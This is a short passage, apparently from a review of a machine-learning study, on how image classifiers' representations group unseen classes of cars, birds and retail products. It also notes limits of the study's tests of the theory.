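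They then trained image classifiers and measured how well their representations grouped images from unseen classes, using datasets of cars, birds and retail products as well as ImageNet. In most cases, grouping was better when the training and unseen classes came from the same domain. Adding related training classes improved grouping, while adding unrelated ones did not. These results fit the theory, but the tests used semantic relatedness as a proxy for the inner product β·μ. The tests also don't distinguish the theory from other explanations of transfer, which also predict that training on more cars helps a network tell new cars apart.
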